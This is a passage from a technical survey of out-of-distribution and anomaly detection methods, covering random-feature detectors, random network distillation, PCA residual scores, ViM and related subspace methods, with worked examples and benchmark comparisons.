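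The nonlinear layer is more useful when the normal features follow a relation that an ellipse cannot describe. For example, suppose four normal images have features (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2), and an anomaly has features (0, 0). The anomaly lies at the mean, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero, and no invertible linear map can change that. A nonlinear layer can replace the two features $x_1,x_2$ with the LeakyReLU outputs for $x_1$, $-x_1$, $x_2$ and $-x_2$. These four outputs add up to 1.98 for every normal image and to 0 for the anomaly. If the detector adds 0.01 to the diagonal of the covariance matrix, the anomaly has a distance of 9.9, compared with about 1.7 for the normal images. The weights in this example are chosen by hand, whereas a random layer needs enough units for some combination of their outputs to approximate such a relation.

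A nonlinear layer also changes how widely the scores scatter, so Yi and colleagues do not prove that it improves detection in general. They tested the effect on 47 tabular datasets from ADBench. They split the average gap between anomalous and normal scores into a part due to the shifted mean and a part due to the extra spread, and divided each by the scatter of the scores. Compared with scoring the raw data, the mean part grew on only 19 datasets, while the spread part grew on 40. The mean shift that LeakyReLU creates is therefore probably not the main reason for the improvement.

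Earlier work had combined random networks with anomaly scores. In 2024, Ryu, Yu and Seo computed the Mahalanobis distance on the outputs of a random network for a few tabular datasets and for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images flattened into vectors. Sejong University's *UNN4AD* (2026) provides the code for this detector. Deep Isolation Forest uses several random networks and scores a point by how few random splits separate it from the others. On ADBench, the mean AUROC was 76.2% for Deep Isolation Forest, 83.5% for the 2024 detector, 86.3% for the best trained detector in the comparison, and 86.4% for PRISM-T, the tabular version of the new method. Mahalanobis scoring of the raw data gave 82.4%, so PRISM-T's random nonlinear layer added four points.

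### PRISM-V

PRISM-V is the version for images. It keeps the spatial layout, so it can also show where an anomaly lies.

1. Crop the image to 224 × 224 pixels and pass it through five blocks. Each block applies a convolution with 128 random filters, instance normalization and LeakyReLU. Instance normalization gives every channel of an image mean zero and standard deviation one, which removes overall differences in brightness and contrast.
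2. Between blocks, blur the feature map slightly before reducing its resolution. The blur makes the result less sensitive to small movements of the object.
3. Enlarge the outputs of blocks 2 to 5 to a common grid of 112 × 112 locations and join them, which gives 4 × 128 = 512 numbers per location.
4. Compute the Mahalanobis distance at each location, using a mean and covariance matrix that belong to that location alone. The covariance matrices come from the reference images and are averages over 3 × 3 neighbouring locations.
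5. Enlarge and smooth the resulting map. The image's score is the average of the highest 1% of its pixel scores.

The network's weights never change, and only the statistics in step 4 depend on the reference set. Keeping separate statistics for each location assumes that the same part of the object appears in the same place in every image.

Yi and colleagues tested PRISM-V on MVTec AD and VisA, two benchmarks for industrial inspection. MVTec AD has 15 categories of objects and textures, including screws, toothbrushes and leather. VisA has 12 categories, such as circuit boards and cashews, and some of its images show several objects at once. For each category, the detector gets a reference set of flawless items and must find the defective ones in the test set. All test images in a category show the same kind of product, so neither benchmark tests whether a detector recognises an unknown object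 class.

The table compares PRISM-V with two trained autoencoder-based detectors and two that use pretrained features. The variational autoencoder (VAE) reconstructs the image and uses the reconstruction error as its score, while GANomaly compares the latent vectors of the original and reconstructed images. PaDiM also stores a mean and covariance for each location, but uses a pretrained network. SubspaceAD measures the feature residual in a much larger pretrained network. The last two columns give the image-level AUROC in percent.

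| Detector | Network parameters | MVTec AD | VisA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANomaly | 9.06 million | 57.9 | 61.7 |
| VAE | 11.1 million | 69.1 | 78.0 |
| PRISM-V | 0.33 million | 92.9 | 87.3 |
| PaDiM | 68.9 million | 96.7 | 90.6 |
| SubspaceAD | 1.14 billion | 99.2 | 98.2 |

PRISM-V did much better than the VAE, even though the VAE's encoder is based on the same architecture and was trained on the normal images. For these defects, comparing random features with stored statistics worked better than learning to reconstruct the image. PRISM-V was still far behind the best pretrained method, SubspaceAD. It misranked about nine times as many pairs as SubspaceAD on MVTec AD and seven times as many on VisA.

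The settings for PRISM-V were chosen on three MVTec AD categories, which are also included in the average for that benchmark. VisA was not used to choose the settings, so the lower result on VisA is a less biased measure of performance.

Performance also varied between products. PRISM-V separated flawless from defective toothbrushes perfectly and beat PaDiM on three of the circuit boards, but it did poorly on screws, capsules and one type of macaroni. In images with many similar objects, the high scores spread from the defect into the normal parts around it. The pixel-level AUROC doesn't reflect much of this spread. It was 99.0% for cashews, but a measure of how well the map covers each separate defect was only 73.1%.

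### Which components matter

PRISM-V averages its ablation results over all 27 categories of the two benchmarks. Each row changes one part of the full model, except the raw-pixel row, which replaces the whole network.

| Version | Image AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| Full model | 90.4 |
| Raw pixels, Mahalanobis distance | 77.7 |
| No LeakyReLU | 87.9 |
| Tanh instead of LeakyReLU | 88.7 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 81.2 |
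| Euclidean distance from the mean | 71.2 |

LeakyReLU accounts for only 2.5 of the 12.7 points that the network gains over raw pixels. Most of the gain appears before the activation, which is consistent with the invariance of the Mahalanobis distance for two reasons. At each location, the raw-pixel version uses only the 12 colour values of a 2 × 2 block, while the convolutions draw on a larger neighbourhood at several scales. Instance normalization is also nonlinear, because it divides by a quantity that depends on the image.

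Normalization and blurring work well only in combination. A version with neither, using max pooling instead of blurred downsampling, reached 82.0%. Adding normalization alone raised this to 83.3%, adding the blur alone to 83.8%, and adding both to 90.4%.

The covariance matrix matters even more. The random features with a Euclidean distance did worse than raw pixels with a Mahalanobis distance, probably because random filters produce many overlapping features with very different spreads.

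Yi and colleagues also took six detectors that normally use pretrained networks and gave those networks random weights. The detectors' AUROC fell to between 60.8% and 79.5%. PaDiM scored highest, probably because it uses a Mahalanobis distance at each location, as PRISM-V does, but was still 10.9 points below PRISM-V. With its pretrained weights, PaDiM averages 94.0% over the same categories. Random weights therefore can't replace trained ones in every detector, and PRISM-V's result depends on an architecture that its designers tuned for random weights.

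### The memory cost of PRISM-V

The 0.33 million weights of PRISM-V take up 1.3 megabytes as 32-bit numbers, but the stored statistics can be far larger. A full covariance matrix for 512 features has 262,144 entries, so storing one for each of the 12,544 grid locations takes about 3.3 billion numbers, or 13 gigabytes, for each type of product. Storing only half of each symmetric matrix would reduce this to 6.6 gigabytes. For comparison, the 1.14 billion weights of SubspaceAD's network take up 4.6 gigabytes, and all products can share them.

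Computing the distances with full matrices also takes about 3.3 billion multiplications per image, more than the roughly 2.5 billion that the five convolution blocks need if each downsampling step halves the resolution.

Using fewer filters saves most of the memory. With 32 instead of 128 filters per block, each location has 128 features, and the full matrices take 0.8 gigabytes. The image AUROC falls from 90.4% to 87.8%, still well above the raw-pixel version. Smaller matrices are also easier to estimate. With 512 features and no more than 512 reference images, a covariance matrix from a single location can be inverted only because the detector adds a constant to its diagonal. Averaging over neighbouring locations provides more data for each estimate, and it improved the image AUROC by 1.8 points on MVTec AD and 1.3 points on VisA.

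The evidence for low compute and memory use is stronger for PRISM-T than for PRISM-V, for which Yi and colleagues report no running times. PRISM-T needs only one covariance matrix of about 1 megabyte. On a CPU, it scored data 18 to 156 times faster than nearest-neighbour and kernel detectors. Setting it up was 38 to 6,824 times faster than training the neural detectors in the comparison.

### Random network distillation

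Random network distillation (RND) also starts from a fixed random network, but it trains a second network to imitate the first. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced it for reinforcement learning, as a reward for game-playing programs that reach unfamiliar situations. In OOD detection, the random network $g$ is called the target, and the predictor $f$ learns to match its output on ID images. The anomaly score is the predictor's remaining error:

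$$s(x)=\lVert f(x)-g(x)\rVert^2$$

The predictor is trained on the correct outputs for ID images only, so its error should be larger on other images. Burda and colleagues tested this on MNIST by training predictors on mixtures of zeros and one other digit. The predictor's error on new images of the other digit was smaller when the mixture contained more examples of that digit.

The predictor could in principle learn to copy the target on every input, and the score would then be zero everywhere. Burda and colleagues acknowledge this but report that ordinary gradient descent did not go that far on MNIST. The problem can return in longer training. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists two serious drawbacks of RND in reinforcement learning, which are that the error fades and that the random network needs a suitable initialization. The inputs also need normalization, because a frozen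 network cannot adapt to their scale and may otherwise give nearly the same output for all of them.

A linear example shows which errors remain after training. Let the target and the predictor each be a single matrix, and let $D_0$ be the difference between them before training. Gradient descent with very small steps, run for a time $t$, gives the score

$$s(x)=\lVert D_0\,e^{-tC}x\rVert^2,$$

where $C$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over the training images. The exponential multiplies the part of $x$ along each eigenvector of $C$ by $e^{-t\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. For $t=1$, a direction with $\lambda=4$ keeps 2% of its original error, and one with $\lambda=0.01$ keeps 99%. The score therefore measures mainly the directions in which the training images have little variation, much like the feature residual. An unfamiliar image can still get a low score if it contains little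 in those directions.

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights, and the variance of their predictions is a common measure of uncertainty. In *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that half the expected squared error of RND equals this variance for infinitely wide networks. When its error is averaged over $K$ outputs, an RND model behaves like an ensemble of $K+1$ networks. In their numerical check, the halved RND error and the ensemble variance moved closer together as the networks became wider, but the check used only ten training points with three coordinates each.

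The proof requires the target and the predictor to have the same architecture, and it applies to infinitely wide networks, which in this setting learn no new features. Practical image networks often meet neither condition. Even an exact match with an ensemble would not guarantee good detection, because the ensemble's members can also agree on an OOD image.

### Blurred images and house numbers

Choi and Chung (2019) found in *Novelty Detection via Blurring* that RND can fail badly on simple images. Their target was most of a ResNet-34 classifier with random weights, and the predictor had two additional blocks. They trained the predictor on CIFAR-10 and measured its error on blurred versions of the test images.

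To blur an image, they treated each colour channel as a 32 × 32 matrix and used singular value decomposition to write it as a weighted sum of up to 32 simple patterns. They then removed the patterns with the smallest weights, which mostly contain fine detail. The predictor's average error was $5.63 \times 10^{-5}$ on the original images and $5.19 \times 10^{-5}$ on the blurred ones, so RND scored the blurred images as more familiar than the originals. Adding random noise at right angles to the image, with 20% of the image's length, raised the error to $6.44 \times 10^{-5}$. Both results agree with the linear example, since blurring removes the detail that the score mainly measures and noise adds to it.

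RND failed similarly on the house numbers in SVHN. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, its AUROC was only 21.1%, and it accepted 99.2% of the house numbers at the usual threshold.

Choi and Chung therefore added blurred images to training. Their method, SVD-RND, uses a second random target $g_1$ alongside the original target $g_0$. The predictor is trained to match $g_0$ on sharp ID images and $g_1$ on their blurred versions, which requires distinguishing the two. The score is still the error relative to $g_0$, which is now large for blurred images. Each additional blur level has its own target.

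The table gives the AUROC in percent. For the "tuned" column, Choi and Chung chose the blur strength using 1,000 images from each OOD dataset. For the last column, they used four blur levels chosen using only the ID images.

| ID data | OOD data | Plain RND | SVD-RND, tuned | SVD-RND, ID images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 21.1 | 98.1 | 96.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 94.1 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
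| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 92.3 | 98.2 | 98.8 |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 7.9 | 98.3 | 98.4 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 18.4 | 96.9 | 93.9 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 21.3 | 96.0 | 92.3 |

Most of the improvement remains without access to OOD images, although using three levels of blur instead of four gave only 83.1% for TinyImageNet against CIFAR-10. The kind of blur also matters. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, ordinary Gaussian blur raised the AUROC on SVHN to only 62.4%. A very weak blur also failed, because the predictor could not distinguish the two versions. The method did less well with LSUN as the ID data, reaching 79.5% against CIFAR-10, compared with 43.0% for plain RND.

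Blurring thus corrects a specific weakness of RND, but the designer has to know that weakness in advance. The method also takes more compute than comparing features that the classifier already produces, because it requires training a new network and passing every test image through the predictor and the original target as well as the classifier.

Choi and Chung also measured how much class information the networks contained by freezing the first 15 layers and training a CIFAR-10 classifier on their output. With a single linear layer as the classifier, accuracy was 36.6% for random weights, 42.1% for the plain RND predictor and 55.6% for the predictor trained with blurred images. With three residual blocks before the linear layer, the random weights reached 86.6%, slightly more than either predictor. The random layers had kept the information about object classes, but a linear layer could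 not extract most of it. A Mahalanobis distance on random features may have the same difficulty with unknown classes, since it also combines the features only linearly before measuring how unusual they are.

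## Learned linear subspaces and the feature residual

The feature residual relies on the principal directions of the ID features, which the designer must estimate from the reference set by PCA, whereas a random matrix does not depend on the reference set.

### The PCA detector

1. Pass the reference images through the backbone, compute the mean $\mu$ of their feature vectors, and subtract it from each vector.
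2. Compute the covariance matrix of the centred vectors and its eigenvectors. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the ID features along its eigenvector.
3. Keep the $q$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix $W$.
4. For a new image, compute $z-\mu$ and the $q$ numbers $u=W^\top(z-\mu)$. The anomaly score is the length of the residual $r=(z-\mu)-Wu$.
5. Set the threshold on ID images from outside the reference set. The principal directions fit the reference images slightly too well, so those images have smaller residuals than new ID images do.

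The detector needs only the length of $r$, so it can skip projecting $u$ back into the full feature space. The shortcut introduced earlier follows from expanding the square:

$$\lVert r\rVert^2=\lVert z-\mu\rVert^2-2(z-\mu)^\top Wu+u^\top W^\top Wu=\lVert z-\mu\rVert^2-\lVert u\rVert^2$$

The middle term equals $-2\lVert u\rVert^2$ because $(z-\mu)^\top W=u^\top$, and the last term equals $\lVert u\rVert^2$ because $W^\top W=I$. With 2,048 features and $q=512$, the shortcut takes about one million multiplications instead of two million. When the residual is small, the shortcut subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so it needs enough numerical precision.

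### Two anomalies and three measurements

Suppose the ID features have mean zero and the covariance matrix diag(9, 1, 0.01), so their standard deviations along the three axes are 3, 1 and 0.1. With $q=2$, the detector keeps the first two axes, and the residual is the absolute value of the third coordinate. The table compares two anomalies. The ID column gives root-mean-square values.

| Measurement | ID images | (0, 0, 0.5) | (12, 0, 0) |
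|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.73 | 5 | 4 |
| Deviation along (1, 1, 1)/√3, in standard deviations | 1 | 0.16 | 3.79 |

The squared Mahalanobis distances are 0.5²/0.01 = 25 and 12²/9 = 16, so both points are clearly unusual. The residual detects the first point but misses the second completely. The direction in the last row represents a typical random projection to one dimension. The ID features have a variance of (9 + 1 + 0.01)/3 ≈ 3.34 along it, almost all from the first two axes. The first anomaly projects to 0.5/√3 ≈ 0.29, which is only 0.16 standard deviations from the mean, while the second is easy to detect.

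The residual is therefore suited to small deviations in directions where ID features hardly vary, and a few random projections are suited to large deviations in directions where they vary a lot. The Mahalanobis distance covers both cases if the covariance matrix is accurate. With $u_i$ as the coordinate along the $i$-th eigenvector and $\lambda_i$ as its eigenvalue, the squared distance splits into two parts:

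$$D_M^2=\sum_{i\le q}\frac{u_i^2}{\lambda_i}+\sum_{i>q}\frac{u_i^2}{\lambda_i},\qquad \lVert r\rVert^2=\sum_{i>q}u_i^2$$

The residual drops the first sum and gives all the directions in the second equal weight. This avoids dividing by tiny eigenvalues, which are hard to estimate, but it discards a lot of information. In a comparison in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a plain PCA detector on a ResNet-50 averaged only 57.4% AUROC with ImageNet as the ID data. Later methods add information from the classifier, reweight the directions, or train them.

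### ViM

A network with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes computes its logits by a linear map, so at least 1,048 independent directions in feature space have no effect on them. The residual can detect deviations in those directions. However, as *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) notes, it is class-agnostic, meaning it ignores which class the image resembles. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), short for virtual-logit matching, combines the residual with the classifier's logits by turning the residual into the logit of one additional class.

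1. Move the origin of the feature space so that the classifier needs no bias term. If the logits are $a=V^\top z+b$, the new origin is $o=-(V^\top)^+b$, where $^+$ denotes the pseudoinverse. ViM uses this point in place of the ID mean.
2. Find the $q$ principal directions of the shifted training features, and compute the residual $r$ of the new image.
3. Multiply its length by a constant $\alpha$ to get the virtual logit $a_0=\alpha\lVert r\rVert$. The constant is the average largest logit of the training images divided by their average residual, which puts the virtual logit on the same scale as the others.
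4. Apply softmax to all $K+1$ logits. The probability of the virtual class is the anomaly score.

Suppose the largest logit averages 10 on the training images and the residual averages 2, so that $\alpha=5$. A new image has logits of 8, 3 and 1 and a residual of 2.4. Its ordinary softmax confidence is 99%, but its virtual logit is 12, which gives the virtual class a probability of 98%. An image with logits of 11, 2 and 1 and a residual of 1.8 has a virtual logit of 9 and a virtual-class probability of 12%.

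The ViM score ranks images in the same order as

$$\alpha\lVert r\rVert-\ln\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{a_k}.$$

The second term is the energy score, a common detector based on logits alone. It can help detect images that fit no class well, but it doesn't reliably detect a point like (12, 0, 0). If the first axis points towards a class, a large deviation along it raises that class's logit, which lowers the anomaly score.

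Wang and colleagues tested ViM with ImageNet as the ID data and four OOD sets: ImageNet-O, iNaturalist (plants and animals), Texture, and OpenImage-O, a set of 17,632 images that they selected by hand. On a large residual network called BiT, ViM had an average AUROC of 90.9%, compared with 86.6% for the best competing method. ViM needs no retraining and takes about as much computation as the classifier's last layer.

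The advantage depends on whether the logits are informative. In *MaRS*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026) trained a linear classifier on the frozen features of a vision transformer for several medical image datasets. ViM averaged 57.4%, close to the 55.8% of softmax confidence, while the PCA residual without logits averaged 85.0%.

*Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) derives the subspace from the classifier alone. Its method, ClaFR, applies singular value decomposition to the last layer's weights and keeps the leading directions. It scales each feature vector to length one, so the squared residual is one minus the squared length of the projection, and the projection length can serve as the score. On a ResNet-50 with five OOD sets, ClaFR averaged 89.3% and ViM 83.6%. ClaFR takes 0.012 milliseconds per image and 12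 mebibytes of total storage, compared with 8.26 milliseconds and 20 gibibytes for a nearest-neighbour search. Because it doesn't need the training images, it suits cases where privacy rules prevent access to them.

### How many directions to keep

There is no agreed way to choose $q$. *In or Out?* (2023) gives ViM's rule as 1,000 directions for networks with at least 2,048 features, 512 for those with 768 to 2,047, and half the number of features for smaller networks. ClaFR keeps enough directions to account for about 90% of the sum of the singular values, and its results varied little between 80% and 95%.

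Designers often use a similar rule for PCA and keep enough directions to explain a fixed share of the variance. In the three-dimensional example, the first axis explains 89.9% of the variance and the first two explain 99.9%. A target of 95% gives $q=2$, but a target of 85% gives $q=1$. With $q=1$, the residual includes the second axis, so its typical value for ID images rises from 0.1 to about 1.0. The anomaly at (0, 0, 0.5) still has a residual of 0.5, which no longer stands out. With $q=3$, every residual is zero. Explained variance depends only on the ID data, so designers cannot use it to predict the directions in which OOD images will deviate.

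A very small $q$ can still work if the detector measures distance inside the subspace. *Dimensionality Reduction for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) reduced each three-dimensional scan to two principal components and used those two numbers to compute the Mahalanobis distance. This detected scans on which a network that outlines the liver performed badly. *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Woodland, Patel and colleagues, 2024) extended the study to four liver models for magnetic resonance imaging and computed tomography. PCA gave better detection on all four models than average pooling, the usual way to shorten such features. UMAP, a nonlinear dimension-reduction method, also beat pooling.

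Part of the reason is probably statistical. The first model was trained on only 337 scans, too few to estimate an invertible covariance matrix for thousands of features. A covariance matrix for two components contains only three distinct numbers. Woodland and colleagues also found that a nearest-neighbour distance did much better than the Mahalanobis distance on raw and average-pooled features. They take this as a reason to doubt that the features form a single elliptical cloud, although a badly estimated covariance matrix could also explain the result.

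This detector discards the residual, so it would catch the anomaly at (12, 0, 0) and miss the one at (0, 0, 0.5). It worked here partly because the scans differed along the main directions, and two components were enough to visibly separate datasets from different institutions. The target also differed from that of most benchmarks, since the detector had to predict the model's failures, whatever their cause. Woodland and colleagues counted a scan as OOD if the model's outline had a Dice score (a measure of overlap with a reference outline) below 95%, or below 80% for models with fewer than two scans above 95%. The test set for the first model had only 27 scans.

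### Dynamic covariance calibration

Unusual training images can inflate the estimated variance in some directions, which makes the Mahalanobis distance less sensitive there. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*, respond by changing the covariance matrix for every new image. They scale the feature vector to length one and take the part $f_r$ that lies in the residual space, the span of the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. They then subtract $f_rf_r^\top$ from the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the features around their class means. The score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean under the new matrix. For a deviation $v$ from a class mean, its square is

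$$v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v-\frac{(v^\top\Sigma^{-1}f_r)^2}{p-1},\qquad p=f_r^\top\Sigma^{-1}f_r.$$

When $p$ is greater than one, the formula of Guo and colleagues makes the distance less sensitive in the direction of the new image, although they explain the step as making it more sensitive. They report that $p$ was far above one in their ImageNet measurements. The adjustment then lowers the distance, and for large $p$ it removes roughly all of the deviation along $f_r$. For example, if $p$ is 101 and the direction of $f_r$ contributes 40 to a squared distance of 60, the new squared distance is 60 − 40.4 = 19.6. Any improvement must therefore come from lowering the distances of ID images by more, relative to their spread, than those of OOD images. This fits Guo and colleagues' observation that the adjusted scores scatter less.

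They tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with two networks and on ImageNet with five, using six OOD sets each time. Over four of the ImageNet networks, the method averaged 88.7%, compared with 87.2% for ViM. Most of the gain came from ResNet-50, where the method reached 87.4% and ViM 83.9%. On a vision transformer, the two were nearly equal at 94.3% and 94.2%.

The restriction to the residual space matters on ResNet-50, where subtracting the whole feature vector instead of $f_r$ reduced the AUROC to 81.9%. Guo and colleagues also replaced $\Sigma$ with the identity matrix, which turns the score into an ordinary Euclidean distance. On ResNet-50 this score reached 87.8% with or without the adjustment, slightly more than the full method, which makes the method's benefit less clear. The covariance matrix helped more on DINO, a transformer trained without labels, where the full method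 reached 91.7% and the adjusted Euclidean distance 89.0%. But the ordinary Mahalanobis distance already reached 91.6% there.

The adjustment helped more on near-OOD images. With CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as ID data and a ResNet-18, it raised the average AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 68.8% to 79.8%. ViM (81.5%) and a nearest-neighbour search (85.4%) still scored higher.

The algorithm inverts a matrix for every image, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of features. For 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, feature extraction took 218 seconds. Ordinary Mahalanobis scoring added 3 seconds and the dynamic version added 17. An implementation could avoid most of this extra time by storing $\Sigma^{-1}$ and using the formula above.

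### Random perturbation of the residual

*Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Huang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents P-OCS, which leaves the principal part of the feature vector unchanged and randomly perturbs the residual. Let the columns of $U_\perp$ be the eigenvectors that PCA leaves out. The method multiplies the coordinates $U_\perp^\top(z-\mu)$ by a random matrix $A$, which combines rotation and scaling. The score is the distance the feature vector moves. The method can repeat this step and sum the distances, but Huang and colleagues found no benefit beyond one step.

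With a single step, the principal part cancels and the score becomes

$$s=\lVert(A-I)\,U_\perp^\top(z-\mu)\rVert.$$

This is the length of the residual after randomly reweighting its directions. An image with no residual, such as the point (12, 0, 0), still scores zero. The random weights also contain no information about the ID data, so there is no obvious reason for them to improve on the plain residual.

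The experiments do not settle the matter, because they compare P-OCS only with softmax confidence, the energy score and the Mahalanobis distance, each after clipping of large activations, and not with the plain PCA residual or ViM. Huang and colleagues tested on a set of skin images and on ImageNet, with scenes, organisms and textures as OOD data for ImageNet. P-OCS performed best in both cases, although Huang and colleagues present the ImageNet results only as bar charts.

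On the skin images, one perturbation step gave an AUROC of 100% and an FPR95 of zero. An incidental difference between the ID and OOD images could explain this perfect separation. Without perturbation, the reported AUROC of 99.77% is inconsistent with the reported FPR95 of 42.04%. That FPR95 means that 5% of the ID images score higher than 42% of the OOD images, so the detector misranks at least 2.1% of the ID-OOD pairs and the AUROC cannot exceed 97.9%.

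Huang and colleagues state that the computation per step grows with the square of the number of features, compared with $q$ times the number of features for the plain residual. They leave out the computation needed to draw a random rotation for every image, which usually grows with the cube of the number of features.

### Whitening the residual space

Measured variances are a better basis for the weights than random numbers. In *MaRS*, Di Salvo and colleagues divide each direction of the residual by its spread among ID images, an operation known as whitening. Their method also replaces PCA with a small autoencoder, which reconstructs the feature vector $z$ through a bottleneck of 128 numbers. If $r$ is now the difference between $z$ and its reconstruction, and $\Sigma_r$ is the covariance matrix of these differences on ID images, the score is

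$$s=r^\top\Sigma_r^{-1}r.$$

Whitening can also make up for a poor choice of $q$. In the earlier example with $q=1$, the residual space had two directions with variances of 1 and 0.01, and the anomaly at (0, 0, 0.5) had a smaller residual than a typical ID image. After whitening, the anomaly's residual has a squared length of 0.5²/0.01 = 25, while the average for ID images is 2. Whitening doesn't help detect the point at (12, 0, 0), because its PCA residual is still zero.

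To find out whether real residuals are this uneven, Di Salvo and colleagues examined MIDOG, a collection of cell images from tissue slides. Over 90% of the variance of the ID residuals lay in less than a third of the principal components. For each component, they divided the mean squared residual of OOD images by that of ID images. On average, this ratio was 1.64 times as high in the remaining low-variance components as in the high-variance ones. A plain residual gives these low-variance components little influence. The OOD images were breast cells from another kind of preparation, a far-OOD set, so the ratio may differ for harder cases.

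The main test used frozen features from a small vision transformer. It covered three shifts on MIDOG, a change from adult to child chest X-rays, and a change from one group of skin lesions to another. Mahalanobis++ is the Mahalanobis distance computed after scaling each feature vector to length one. The entries are AUROC in percent.

| Detector | MIDOG, new scanner | MIDOG, near-OOD | MIDOG, far-OOD | Chest X-ray | Skin | Average |
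|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA residual | 92.1 | 82.9 | 100.0 | 92.9 | 57.3 | 85.0 |
| Autoencoder, plain length | 86.5 | 77.8 | 99.9 | 92.7 | 50.9 | 81.6 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 92.6 | 83.8 | 100.0 | 93.1 | 57.2 | 85.3 |
| MaRS | 93.4 | 83.4 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 59.2 | 86.0 |

Whitening raised the autoencoder's average by 4.4 points, but this put it only one point above the PCA residual, because the unwhitened autoencoder had done worse than PCA. The comparison lacks a whitened PCA residual, which would show whether the autoencoder is needed. Every detector was close to chance on the skin images, which had only 1,535 training examples.

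Unlike Mahalanobis++, MaRS needs no class labels. Training its autoencoder takes 50 passes over the stored features. MaRS should need little computation at test time, since the autoencoder has about 200,000 weights and the covariance matrix about 150,000 entries, but Di Salvo and colleagues report no running times. The method must use features from before the backbone's final normalization layer, because that layer evens out the variances that whitening relies on.

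### Subspaces trained with outliers

All the detectors so far leave the backbone unchanged. Shen and colleagues instead retrain it together with the subspaces, using outlier images as stand-ins for unknown inputs. This approach, called outlier exposure, usually trains the classifier to give uniform class probabilities for the outliers. Their method, RecOE, learns one subspace for ID features and another for outlier features. The anomaly score is the squared residual from the ID subspace minus the squared residual from the outlier subspace, so it is high for images that fit the outlier subspace better.

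Training adds three terms to the classification loss. The first fits each subspace to its own images, the second penalises small residuals from the opposite subspace, and the third penalises directions shared by the two subspaces. The second term is meant to stop applying once the residual reaches a set margin. On ImageNet that margin is 5, but the features have length one before centring, so a squared residual can never exceed 4 and the term always applies. The subspaces have 64 dimensions for CIFAR-10 and 512 for ImageNet. Training begins with half of these dimensions and adds the rest in stages.

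On CIFAR-10, with small ImageNet images as outliers, RecOE averaged an AUROC of 98.7% and an FPR95 of 4.4%, compared with 97.5% and 13.8% for standard outlier exposure. The ImageNet experiments used a ResNet-50 backbone and took outliers from the larger ImageNet-21K collection. The entries are AUROC in percent.

| OOD data | Plain PCA | Mahalanobis++ | RecOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 52.0 | 90.7 | 98.4 |
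| SUN (scenes) | 44.8 | 84.1 | 91.3 |
| Places (scenes) | 45.2 | 78.9 | 85.7 |
| Textures | 87.8 | 98.8 | 88.8 |
| Average | 57.4 | 88.1 | 91.1 |

RecOE accepted 7.9% of the iNaturalist images at the usual threshold, and Mahalanobis++ accepted 50.2%. For textures the order reversed, with 55.1% for RecOE and 5.7% for Mahalanobis++. This is probably because ImageNet-21K contains many plants and animals but few close-ups of surfaces, so training with the outliers helped more on some OOD sets than on others. The comparison also favours RecOE because its retrained network classified 75.7% of the ID images correctly, while the detectors without retraining used a network that was 68.7% accurate.

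The second subspace contributes little. A version trained and tested with only the ID subspace reached 90.6%, half a point less than the full method. Retraining the backbone matters more, since RecOE reached only 88.2% with a frozen backbone, about the same as Mahalanobis++, which needs no outliers. Freezing the backbone cut training time on ImageNet from 4,351 to 449 seconds per pass over the data. On CIFAR-10, the full method took 18.4% longer per pass than standard outlier exposure. At test time, the detector only has to store and apply two small matrices.

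Shen and colleagues also tried a less convenient source of outliers, using 100 ImageNet classes as ID data and 800 others as outliers. They tested on the same four OOD sets. RecOE had a lower FPR95 than standard outlier exposure (63.6% versus 69.2%), but its AUROC was five points lower, at 80.8%.

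## Kernel subspaces for curved feature distributions

In the comparison with RecOE, the plain PCA residual did little better than chance on ImageNet, and its AUROC was below 50% on both sets of scene photographs. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) attributes this weakness to differences in length between ID and OOD feature vectors and to structure in the features that a flat subspace cannot describe.

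### How feature length misleads PCA

PCA subtracts the ID mean from every feature vector, including those of OOD images. Suppose three ID images have features (8, 6), (10, 6) and (12, 6). Their mean is (10, 6), the only principal direction is horizontal, and all three residuals are zero. A new image at (5, 3) points in the same direction as the mean but is half as long. Another new image at (6, 6) points in a direction that no ID image shares. The table shows their residuals before and after dividing every feature vector by its length.

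| Image | Residual, raw features | Residual, features of length one |
|---|---|---|
| ID images | 0 | at most 0.003 |
| (5, 3) | 3 | 0.003 |
| (6, 6) | 0 | 0.024 |

Suppose one image has a feature vector of unusual length but ordinary direction, and a second has a feature vector of unusual direction. The residual computed from the raw features is large for the first image but does not reflect the second's unusual direction. Scaling every vector to length one places them all on a circle, where the second image's direction moves it off the straight line that best fits the ID images. The scaling also makes the first image indistinguishable from an ID image, which loses useful information if its length was a real sign that it was OOD.

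Short vectors can also make the residual too small, as Zhou found with feature autoencoders, and this probably explains the AUROC below 50%. Fang and colleagues instead emphasize the mean, because scaling the features on CIFAR-10 brought the ID and OOD means closer together and so made the ID mean a better centre for both groups. The means cannot be the whole explanation, because a detector could use the gap between them to tell the groups apart.

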